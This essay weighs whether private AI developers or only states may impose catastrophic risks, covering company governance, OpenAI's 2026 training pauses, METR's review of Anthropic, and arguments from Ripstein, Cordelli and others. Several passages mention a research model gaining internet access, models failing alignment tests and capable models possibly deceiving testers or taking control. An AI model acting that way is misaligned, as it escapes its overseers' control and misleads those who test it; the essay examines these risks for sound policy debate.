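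The trust's power to block company decisions is less certain than its power to choose directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to prevent a release would therefore have to work mainly through the directors they had chosen. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

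Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

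### Google DeepMind

Alphabet's board controls Google DeepMind as it controls any other part of the business, with no trust, foundation or public-benefit charter in between. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks.

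Shareholders can at least question a company about the risks they know of. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed at the time. A company may work on a danger without mentioning it, but its shareholders could not learn this from its public documents.

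### Why the threat of damages is too weak

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This incentive works for most products, but it fails when the harm could exceed the company's assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this failure in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation that Reuters expected Anthropic to reach, and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people. If a court awarded $1 million for each death, damages would total $100 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 trillion. The company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. If spending $20 billion on safety would remove the danger, a company that had to pay for all the harm would spend it, but one that considered only its own expected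 loss would not.

Shareholders are even better protected, because they can lose only the value of their shares. Insurance would cover damages up to the policy's limit, but no insurer could pay $100 trillion either. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The company's directors and shareholders would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the same reason did not guarantee a careful review at Brookhaven.

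### The pauses of 2026

Because lawsuits cannot discipline the companies, much depends on whether the companies will stop themselves. OpenAI did so more than once in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

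OpenAI also gave up a product launch. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These pauses cost money in a close race, and they are good evidence that companies will sometimes hold back. They were also short. OpenAI was regulating itself when it set the standard, judged that it had failed to meet it, and decided when it was safe to resume. The US Department of Energy also regulates itself, but Congress chose that arrangement.

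In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

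Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see material that counted against the company. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, the reassurance won't last, because the company's business is to make them more capable.

### The taxi at the lifting bridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the companies have no right to continue. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. Any sane passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

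Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, and notes three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly larger on both sides, and the driver asked his passengers while Altman asked almost none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

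The difference in stakes is less favourable to him than he suggests. Five minutes is a trivial gain, whereas a technology that cured most diseases might save more people than a 1 per cent risk would be expected to kill. But the risk should be weighed against the lives lost by waiting. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI were going to abolish death, a year's delay would lead to no more than about 60 million deaths. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed the risk. Someone who wants to go ahead has to argue that it would remove much less of the risk.

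Häggström also argues that risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and has put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. At 2 per cent a release, the chance of surviving 35 releases is about 49 per cent (0.98 to the power of 35). To keep the total risk over those releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

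This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. But the releases may share one unknown, such as whether current training methods produce trustworthy models at all. If so, each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too, and the total risk is lower than the multiplication suggests. This evidence is weak, because the models become more capable and might behave differently once they could succeed in taking control. The calculation is still a good objection to any company that judges each model separately and never adds up the total risk.

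Much depends on the size of the risk. Häggström puts the current level "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", and he reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent. These are personal judgments about where AI development is heading, and METR's review of Anthropic's 2026 models does not support a figure that high for models already in use. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small, and he thinks their tests cannot show this. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, a capable model might deceive them, and the testing itself exposes staff to a model that nobody has yet shown to be safe. METR's doubts about its own methods support his argument. A fair conclusion is that nobody can currently justify either a high or a negligible figure, and that this uncertainty is a poor basis for proceeding.

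Häggström accepts Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would halt most large projects. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Hardly any technology has passed that test, and CERN's collider did not. Häggström could answer that physicists had strong evidence that the collider was harmless, whereas the leaders of AI companies describe their own work as a possible cause of extinction. On that reasoning, the need for explicit consent grows with the risk, so his argument depends on how sound his estimate of the danger is.

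### The companies' defence

In a free society, people do not need permission for what the law does not forbid. The companies can argue that this freedom has produced most useful inventions, and that an official who had to approve every new idea would have blocked many of them. The freedom makes sense when mistakes are limited, because lawmakers can see the harm and then change the law, but they would get no second attempt after a global catastrophe. It also matters whether the companies want to remain unregulated. In a letter about California's approach to AI regulation, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if rules had held back the state's aerospace industry, though it also favoured making companies follow federal and global safety arrangements.

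The companies can also point out that nobody has to use their products and that a great many people do. Customers who know the danger can accept it for themselves, but not for the farmer in Bolivia. She may benefit too, if AI leads to cheaper medicines, and under Hansson's rule that would count in the companies' favour. But the companies have no obligation to make sure she receives those medicines, which weakens the point.

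The argument from competition is harder to dismiss. If a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. If the world faces a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe without the careful company and 9 per cent with it, the company makes everyone safer by taking part, even though its own models are dangerous. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing in this light, taking it to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

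Häggström points out that distrust of existing developers helped to inspire OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in turn, and each added another competitor to the race. Each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but together they create the danger. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that essays by Altman and Amodei both present the arrival of very advanced AI as inevitable, which makes it harder to see that building it is a choice. The competition argument gives a company a reason to support rules that also bind its rivals, but not a right to decide for everyone else how much risk is acceptable while those rules are missing.

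### Publishing principles is not asking permission

The companies do explain themselves in public. In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) praises the document's seriousness but argues that transparency does not give the company legitimate authority, because publishing a document does not make a company accountable to the people the document affects. He also doubts that voluntary principles last, since OpenAI announced personalized advertising in 2026 after Altman had called it a last resort.

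Abiri's best example is a dispute in which he thinks Anthropic behaved well. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Abiri argues that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, which should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. The dispute is also a reason not to trust a public body merely because it is public, since the department wanted fewer limits than the company did.

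In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. The participants were all American, and they were not asked whether a company should build a more dangerous model.

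Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* describes a 2016 interview in which Altman said that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because he himself would resent having no part in such a decision. OpenAI never created the board.

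## Is there a good argument that only a state may impose such risks?

The governance board that Altman described in 2016 would have given outsiders a say in OpenAI's decisions, but OpenAI would have chosen whether to create it, whom to include and how long to keep it. If OpenAI's control over the board is a good objection, no company can answer it by being careful or generous, and only states may make decisions that endanger everyone.

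Four arguments could support a yes, but none of them shows that only a state may run a dangerous machine. Two come from work by philosophers and lawyers on whether a state may hand tasks such as prisons, war and welfare to private firms. Applying them to colliders and AI models goes beyond that work. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the law professor Alexander Volokh (2026) reviewed the main books arguing against such privatization and rejected their arguments. The other two arguments concern risk itself. The better of the four show that nobody should be the judge of how much danger they may impose on others, which applies to public laboratories as well as companies.

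### Choosing in everyone's name

Suppose someone fences off land that nobody owns. Everyone else now has a duty to keep out, even while she is away, although none of them agreed to it. Arthur Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, asks how one person's choice can impose this duty on others. Following Immanuel Kant, he answers that it cannot do so on its own. A unilateral will, one party's own choice, is not a law for anyone else. Her choice binds others only if an omnilateral will, a choice in the name of everyone it binds, has given people a general power to acquire land. In Kant's view, a people can choose together only through public institutions: a legislature that makes the rules, an executive that enforces them and courts that settle disputes.

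Applied to catastrophic risk, the argument runs as follows:

1. One private party's choice cannot settle what everyone else has to put up with. Only a choice in everyone's name can do that.
2. To impose a catastrophic risk is to settle what everyone else has to put up with.
3. Only public institutions can choose in everyone's name.
4. So only public institutions may impose a catastrophic risk.

Ripstein's own distinction between acts that put people under new duties and acts that merely change their surroundings casts doubt on extending the argument from fences to risks. Someone who takes a group of children along a quiet trail may spoil it for walkers who want solitude, but the walkers have the same rights as before. A collider likewise makes the Bolivian farmer's surroundings more dangerous without giving her new duties, so on this reading she has no Kantian complaint unless it harms her.

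Ripstein's discussion of care gives her a better argument. Everyone has a right not to be injured by others, but that right doesn't specify how careful others must be. If a shout startles someone at the edge of a cliff, neither she nor the shouter may decide for both of them whether the shout wronged her. If people owed each other only their best efforts, Ripstein writes, "your right to my forbearance would depend on my abilities and judgments". The law therefore demands the care of a reasonable person, whatever the individual thinks. A company that writes its own safety policy, tests its own model and finds that the model has passed is doing what Ripstein rules out, because how much safety the farmer can demand then depends on what the company considers safe enough.

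This is a good argument even without the analogy with land, but its conclusion is narrower than the one in the list. The landowner acts on her own initiative, under a power that everyone has conferred, and Ripstein sees nothing wrong with that. By the same reasoning, a company could run a dangerous machine if the law limited the danger and someone other than the company judged whether the machine was within the limit.

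Chiara Cordelli's lecture *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, which overlaps with her book *The Privatized State* (2020), argues that Ripstein makes it too easy to act in the public's name. On what she calls the mandate view, anyone the public has authorized acts in its name as long as their outward conduct stays within the mandate. She imagines a foreign spy who infiltrates the American government and does the job impeccably to avoid discovery. The spy fulfils the mandate but does not act in the name of the American people. An official who works only for her paycheck does, because the mandate does not exclude that motive. Cordelli therefore adds the condition that the agent must not act for reasons that the authorization excludes.

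Cordelli's real example is WorkOpts, a firm that ran welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for a tenth of them, while its parent company required a profit of 8 per cent. The managers met both targets by cutting the time caseworkers spent with each person and concentrating on the people who were easiest to employ. None of the hard-to-place clients found a job. Cordelli's objection would stand even if the results had been better. She argues that a state has no right to use its power over citizens to earn money for shareholders, so it cannot pass such a right on to a contractor. In her view, the managers stopped acting in the state's name when they interpreted their contract with the profit target in mind.

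A frontier AI developer does not claim to act for any government, so most of its work falls outside this argument. But Cordelli's point still applies when the law leaves the developer to make a judgment that the public ought to make, such as whether an ambiguous test result counts as a pass. A company that needs the revenue from a launch has a reason to read the result generously, and that reason does not come from the public.

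### Acting for people and acting in their name

A company that cures a disease acts for the farmer in Bolivia in the sense that she benefits, but she had no part in its decisions. The law professors Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, in *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), build a theory of political authority on this difference. They hold that public institutions can act in citizens' name, and that citizens can then be responsible for what the institutions do. Their argument, with a fourth line that extends it to catastrophic risk, looks like this:

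1. For some decisions, people are free and equal only if the decision is in some sense their own.
2. A decision is their own if it reflects their perspectives and one can attribute it to them, so that they share responsibility for it.
3. Public officials can decide in this way, but private companies cannot, because they pursue purposes of their own.
4. A decision to endanger everyone is one that must be people's own.
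5. So only public officials may take it.

As Volokh explains, the theory does not require officials to consult citizens on every decision. Officials have to defer to the community's judgment instead of their own, even though most tasks leave room for discretion. They can do this because they belong to a body of colleagues who work out together what the public interest requires, and because politicians can step in to change how that body works.

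The argument that only a state may impose catastrophic risks depends on what kind of thing such a risk is. Dorfman and Harel think that some goods change their nature when a private party supplies them. Their main examples are punishment and war. Punishment condemns a wrongdoer on the community's behalf, so a company that locks someone up in an identical cell is doing something else. But a discovery about particles or a cure for cancer is the same whoever produces it. Dorfman and Harel also limit their account of war to wars that serve a state's own interests, such as self-defence, and allow that anyone might fight for an end that belongs to no particular state, such as stopping a massacre abroad. An AI company that says it works for all humanity could claim the same exemption.

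A defender could reply that only a public body may impose the danger, whoever makes the discovery. A state may conscript soldiers and send them to the front, but a company may not, however good its cause. Risking the lives of everyone on Earth looks more like conscription than research. This reply is the most promising way to extend the theory.

Defenders of the theory also have to explain how anyone can decide from the perspective of millions of people. Volokh gives the example of a friend buying him a present. She may know his tastes in detail and honestly try to choose what he would choose, but the choice is still hers. An official acting for a whole population has the further problem that its members disagree with one another. Dorfman and Harel answer that an authority need only be sufficiently representative overall, and that people who disagree about a decision may agree on the procedure.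 That is reasonable for taxes or speed limits but harder to accept for a risk of extinction, since the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi suggests that people may share no single view of such gambles for an official to defer to.

An earlier article by Dorfman and Harel, *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), makes a weaker claim that applies to every service, from prisons to forestry. When a state puts its tasks in private hands, citizens lose their link to the decisions, and with it some of their sense of shared responsibility. This loss counts against private control but does not rule it out. Volokh doubts that the loss is inevitable. He imagines private prisons so controversial that their chief executives constantly testify before hostile legislators and citizens watch them more closely than they watched the public ones. The Brookhaven case supports his doubt, since the laboratory was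 public and Johnson's history of the collider describes no vote on strangelets.

### Power without checks

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and some threw rocks or waved guns. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted "to be part of their beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm think that she had been wronged even though the car missed her son.

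They call the wrong domination, which means being exposed to another's power to interfere with you at their discretion, without effective checks. The idea comes from republican political theory, and its classic example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. He is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Maheshwari and Nyholm look for power that someone can use at will and with impunity. An argument for reserving catastrophic risks to states would go like this:

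1. It wrongs people to hold power over them that one can use at will and with impunity.
2. Whoever can expose people to a grave danger that they cannot avoid or contest holds such power, unless someone else can effectively stop them.
3. Others can effectively stop a state, but not a private company.
4. So only states may expose people to such dangers.

The first two arguments apply better to catastrophic risk than to self-driving cars, because the family in Chandler could at least have moved away. The companies also closely resemble the kind master, since OpenAI's pauses in 2026 made people safer only for as long as the company chose.

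The contrast between states and companies is the argument's weak point, and Maheshwari and Nyholm do not rely on it. Arizona's government had approved the tests, but no rule required anyone to consult the residents, so the approval gave them no control. The companies had also moved their testing from places like California to escape stricter safety rules, and a check does little if a company can avoid it by moving. Public bodies can have unchecked power too. By this standard, Brookhaven, which the courts were unlikely to stop, had more arbitrary power over its neighbours than the coal company had over the railway.

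Maheshwari and Nyholm add that a risk that creates such a relationship is probably impermissible whatever its benefits. This goes too far. If an unregulated laboratory had the only vaccine against a pandemic that was killing millions, it would be better to impose checks on it quickly than to stop its work.

### A fair exchange of dangers

Hansson's rule asks less about power and more about shares. To turn it into an argument for the state, one would have to add something about who can provide a fair system of risk-taking:

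1. A person has to bear a risk from others only if it belongs to a system of shared risks and benefits that works for her.
2. A company cannot provide such a system by itself, because it owes nothing to most of the people it endangers.
3. A state can provide one, because it can limit dangers, tax those who gain and compensate those who lose.
4. So people have to bear catastrophic risks only when a state imposes them.

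The argument's last step does not follow. Even where the state maintains the system, private people and firms create most of the dangers within it, such as those from cars and factories. If a government taxed an AI company and spent the money on medicines for the people the company endangered, the company could satisfy Hansson's rule as well as a public laboratory could.

Klaus Steigleder sets stricter terms in *Risk and Rights* (2012). He doubts that an exchange of risks can justify even driving, because pedestrians and cyclists do not endanger drivers in return, and it is hard to tell whether the different risks people impose on each other balance out. He accepts a social practice that endangers people if it protects each of them from greater dangers and nothing safer would do so. Society must then insure everyone against the harm, those who gain most should contribute most, and no group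 may permanently bear the worst of the danger.

Insurance is no help against extinction, so Steigleder's test now requires only that the risk prevent a greater one. Anyone who wanted to run the one-in-a-million machine would have to show that the people it endangered would be in more danger without it, whether a state or a company owned the machine.

A Kantian would add that the fairness of an exchange does not entitle anyone to impose it. Ripstein points out that nobody may force you to take part in an arrangement merely because it benefits you. Hansson's rule describes a good decision about risk, but whoever makes that decision must still be entitled to make it.

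### What about drivers?

Nozick's example of driving is a problem for any argument that derives a ban on private risk-taking from a general principle about risk. Drivers endanger strangers every day without asking them, so such a principle might ban driving too.

Steigleder gives the most careful answer, which starts from two principles. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. The right not to be exposed takes priority because the people in danger have no control over whether the other person acts.

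He then divides risks according to whose rights a general rule would damage more. A ban on minor risks would restrict people's freedom too much. Someone with a bad cold may usually go to work, and someone who borrows an ordinary book may drink coffee while reading it, provided she can afford to replace it. A ban on deadly risks to single individuals that a careful person can control, such as the risks of attentive driving, would also restrict freedom too much. He forbids all other risks unless there is a special reason to allow them. These include any risk of a catastrophe affecting a great many people, even one that appears controllable.

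So a person may drive, but a company may not risk the survival of the human race. Good intentions make little difference. In Steigleder's view, a parent rushing a badly injured child to hospital may break the speed limit only if she can still control the car. He thinks an emergency might justify imposing a small risk on some people for a very good chance of saving others, but not a permanent practice of endangering people.

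The other arguments can also account for driving. For a Kantian, a driver who keeps to a speed limit set by the public imposes risk in the right way. Maheshwari and Nyholm observe that ordinary drivers depend on each other's precautions, whereas a drunk driver puts other people's lives at his mercy. Even Nozick, who wanted a minimal state, thought that people could forbid a risky activity if they compensated those whom the ban seriously disadvantaged.

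Steigleder admits that the line between minor and serious risks is blurred and may differ between cultures, though extinction is serious wherever the line is drawn. He counts only real or realistic possibilities of harm as risks. If the cosmic-ray evidence is sound, CERN's collider imposed no risk of catastrophe in this sense and needed no special justification. AI developers cannot make the same argument while their own leaders describe extinction as a realistic outcome.

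### Officials use their own judgment too

Volokh questions whether independent public agencies are any better than companies if the trouble with companies is that they decide for themselves. The United States designed bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission so that politicians could not easily direct them. Juries apply their own views when deciding whether a defendant was negligent, and a politician who tried to guide them would be committing a crime. Dorfman and Harel accept independent agencies as public even though politicians cannot readily step in, and Volokh thinks this exception could be broad enough to defeat their theory.

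They reply that an official in an independent agency holds a mandate from the political community, which the community may withdraw whenever it thinks the agency is serving it badly. A private firm holds a right against the community, which the community has to respect even when it thinks the firm is serving it badly. Volokh calls the difference illusory. A government that is unhappy with a contractor can let the contract run out, or break it and pay damages, but it has to change the law to overrule an independent agency, and that may be harder.

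Volokh is right about contractors, but no government hired frontier AI developers to build their models, so there is no contract to run out. They own their computers and model weights, and a government needs a law that lets it stop them. The distinction between a mandate and a right is therefore real in their case, although a legislature could remove most of the difference by making permission to do the work revocable.

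Critics have also challenged Cordelli on the discretion of officials. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (2022) argues that public agencies face much the same legitimacy problem as the private firms she condemns. Making agencies more democratic would help, but would undermine the reason for having professional agencies. As Volokh describes it, Cordelli proposes putting members of the public, chosen by lot, on agency boards and letting them veto regulations. Volokh wonders why a veto by a few randomly chosen citizens is not just another private choice imposed on everyone else.

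Cordelli can still appeal to a difference of purpose. A public office exists only because the public created it, and its holder owes loyalty to public purposes alone. A firm already has its own purposes and owes the state only what the contract says. Serving shareholders is therefore a manager's job, whereas an official who serves private ends corrupts the office. This difference is real, and it is a reason to expect companies to judge danger worse than officials do, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will judge it well. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider wanted its results, and on Cordelli's test they look more like the official who works for a paycheck than like the spy.

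### Can a contract or a statute supply what a company lacks?

Volokh argues mainly that a government can make any public duty a condition of private work. It can insist on transparency, public hearings, a right to intervene and a right to end the arrangement without penalty, and a firm that dislikes the terms need not sign. A legislature can also impose the same duties by statute on everyone who does a certain kind of work. Similarly, American courts already recognize the same constitutional rights for inmates of private prisons as for inmates of public ones.

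Dorfman and Harel concede that a firm's employees could in principle count as public officials, but they call the case "fantastic" because the firm would have to abandon the purposes for which it exists. Cordelli says that a firm bound by the duties of public officials would no longer be private in the sense that matters. Volokh answers that a firm could make a profit while following the state's direction. He imagines a company, Rent-a-Bureaucrat, that trains civil servants cheaply, hires them out to agencies that direct all their work, and pays its shareholders out of the savings. He complains that opponents who call this company public are using the word to mean whatever they approve of.

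Whether a laboratory is public or private hardly matters to the question of who may impose a catastrophic risk, since both sides would accept a private laboratory that was fully answerable to the public for its decisions about danger. But Volokh's argument supports a company only once its legal duties are in force. The legislature's power to impose those duties does not excuse a company for acting before they are imposed.

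Cordelli has a more practical worry, which Volokh also reports. When a government stops doing a job, the people who know how to do it leave for private firms, and before long the government has to hire other firms to do the monitoring. Volokh replies that he can tell whether painters have done a good job on his house without being able to paint. But the faults of an AI model may not be visible in the way that those of a paint job are, as METR's doubts about its own methods suggest. A government that wants to supervise such work probably needs some people who could do it themselves.

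Competition, another common remedy for private power, may not protect people from dangerous laboratories. Pietro Maffettone (2024), in *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, suggests that if twenty firms assessed applications for benefits, applicants who could choose among them might have more power than they have over a government office. People endangered by a laboratory cannot choose another one, and more competing firms may simply add sources of danger.

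### Three laboratories

Three cases show how far the arguments are objections to private control rather than to something else. In the first, a contractor runs a nuclear weapons laboratory that the government owns, as in the United States. In the second, a dictator's government owns a laboratory and runs it with its own employees. In the third, a company develops dangerous technology under a licence that the law requires before work starts. The licence depends on meeting a stated standard and can be revoked.

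| Argument | Contractor-run weapons laboratory | Dictatorship's laboratory | Licensed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripstein's Kantian argument | Passes if the law authorizes the danger and someone else judges compliance | Fails | Passes on the same conditions |
| Cordelli's stricter version | Fails where profit shapes its judgments | Fails | Fails where it makes public judgments for profit |
| Dorfman and Harel's argument from representation | Passes only if officials can direct the work | Fails unless it really defers to citizens | Passes, at some cost, unless such risks are for the state alone |
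| Maheshwari and Nyholm's argument from domination | Depends on who checks the department | Fails | Passes if a regulator can stop it |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Depends on whether the weapons make people safer | Could pass | Passes if those in danger gain enough |

At the weapons laboratory, the contractor is less worrying than the Department of Energy, which can dismiss the contractor but largely regulates itself. Kant wanted the branches of government separated so that no one body would both make the rules and judge whether anyone had broken them. Replacing the contractor with civil servants would satisfy Cordelli but would not solve that problem. The laboratory is also closer than a collider to Dorfman and Harel's original examples, because its purpose is military and they regard war as a task that must remain public.

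The dictatorship's laboratory is public in the everyday sense, with state money, state employees and a ministry in charge, but it still does badly on most of these arguments. Ripstein argues that when law does not bind the executive, its officials act on their own initiative like any private person. A gentle dictator is like the kind master. Volokh notes that under Dorfman and Harel's definition, the officials of a corrupt authoritarian state would not count as public, while the staff of a suitably organized company could. According to Maffettone, Cordelli also accepts that there may be a case for handing some responsibilities to private firms when a state is corrupt or barely works. Only fair exchange could favour the dictator, if he kept the danger low and shared the benefits widely, which is a good reason not to rely on that argument alone.

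The licensed company does better than the dictatorship on almost every count, so state ownership cannot be what gives a laboratory the right to endanger people. Ripstein objects to unchecked power, as do Maheshwari and Nyholm, and today's AI developers are open to both objections because they still make most of the decisions about danger themselves. Hansson objects to an unfair distribution of danger and benefit. Only Cordelli, and Dorfman and Harel, object to private status itself, and only for tasks that belong to the public.

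Part of Cordelli's objection holds even under a strict licence. A licence cannot cover every doubtful test result in advance, so people whose employer profits from going ahead will have to make some judgments about danger. A regulator can reduce the number of these judgments by deciding doubtful cases itself, but it will learn of many of those cases only if the company reports them.

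## Does a say in the decision count for more than a good result?

Strict licensing of private companies can meet most of the arguments for leaving catastrophic risks to the state. Most people judge institutions by simpler tests, such as whether they were elected and whether their work has turned out well. Much of the writing on how these tests relate is about the European Union, whose court and central bank have great power over people who did not elect them.

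In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf took both tests from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which decisions express what the people bound by them want. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, in which decisions serve their common interest by solving problems that individuals and markets cannot. When a town needs a new water supply, a decision to build a reservoir has input legitimacy if the residents vote for it and output legitimacy if the reservoir gives everyone clean water. Scharpf wanted to explain why people should obey decisions they dislike, while the question here is why they should put up with a danger they dislike.

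Vivien Schmidt (2010) argued in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that the two tests leave out what happens between the vote and the result. This stage has what Schmidt called throughput legitimacy when the process is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to the groups it affects. The town's decision has throughput legitimacy if the council publishes the engineers' reports, listens to the farmers whose land it will flood and answers for how it spends the money. Schmidt counts a government as legitimate when its citizens accept it, but the two tests and throughput legitimacy work equally well for asking whether an institution has a right to act.

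Schmidt also rejects the assumption that a policy must be good because independent experts produced it. A national expert agency works in the "shadow of politics", because elected politicians created it and can change it or its decisions. The European Union's court is much harder to correct, since overturning a ruling based on the EU treaties requires every member state to agree. By this standard, CERN's physicists are like a national agency, because the Council could have stopped the collider despite their reports. The experts at an AI company mostly work without this kind of control by elected politicians.

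### Institutions without a world electorate

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which affect people everywhere but answer to no world electorate. They reject three simple tests. The consent of all states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but officials settle many matters that voters never see, and democracies tend to disregard foreigners. The third test, world democracy, would need a worldwide public that does not exist.

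Under their own standard, an institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states, must not persist in violating basic human rights, and must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed. It must also do what it says it does. The United Nations failed badly on this last condition with its Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The more of these conditions an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

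Finally, outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge the institution and to challenge whom it answers to. Accountability to the wrong people does not help. The World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors, much as a company is to its shareholders.

Buchanan and Keohane had rule-making bodies in mind, so their standard must be adapted to cover a laboratory, though its requirement of openness applies unchanged. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution performs well, but they can usually tell whether it is hiding information. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who has good reason to suspect the car if the seller will not let a mechanic examine it.

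### Four institutions compared

| Institution | Input: who had a say | Throughput: who checks the danger | Output: what people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member governments vote, and people elsewhere do not | Reviewers whom CERN appoints, in published reports | Discoveries, and no disaster so far |
| Secret weapons plant | Elected leaders order the work, but few voters know about it | Officials and contractors, in secret | Perhaps a safer country, and harm that neighbours cannot measure |
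| Licensed nuclear utility | A legislature passed the licensing law, and residents can often speak at hearings | A separate regulator that can withdraw the licence | Electricity, and an accident record that outsiders can examine |
| Frontier AI developer | Founders, shareholders and trustees vote, and the public mostly does not | Mostly the company, with some outside reviewers it lets in | Useful products, and no global catastrophe so far |

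The weapons plant does better on input than one might expect, because voters chose the leaders who ordered it. But secrecy weakens its input, throughput and output, since people cannot vote on, check or assess a danger they have not heard of. The utility's advantage is mainly in throughput, because someone outside the company can shut down a reactor even though hardly anyone voted for it.

The AI developer does best on output, and its defenders usually argue from its results. One of those results, the absence of a catastrophe, counts for very little.

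### What thirty safe years can prove

Surgeons face a smaller version of the same problem. In the 1990s, some reported series of endoscopic operations in which no patient had died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that this did not mean the operations were safe. They recommended a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If none of n patients suffers a complication, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

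The same rule applies to years without an accident. Suppose an accident has the same probability, p, every year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n years safely is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of luck would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

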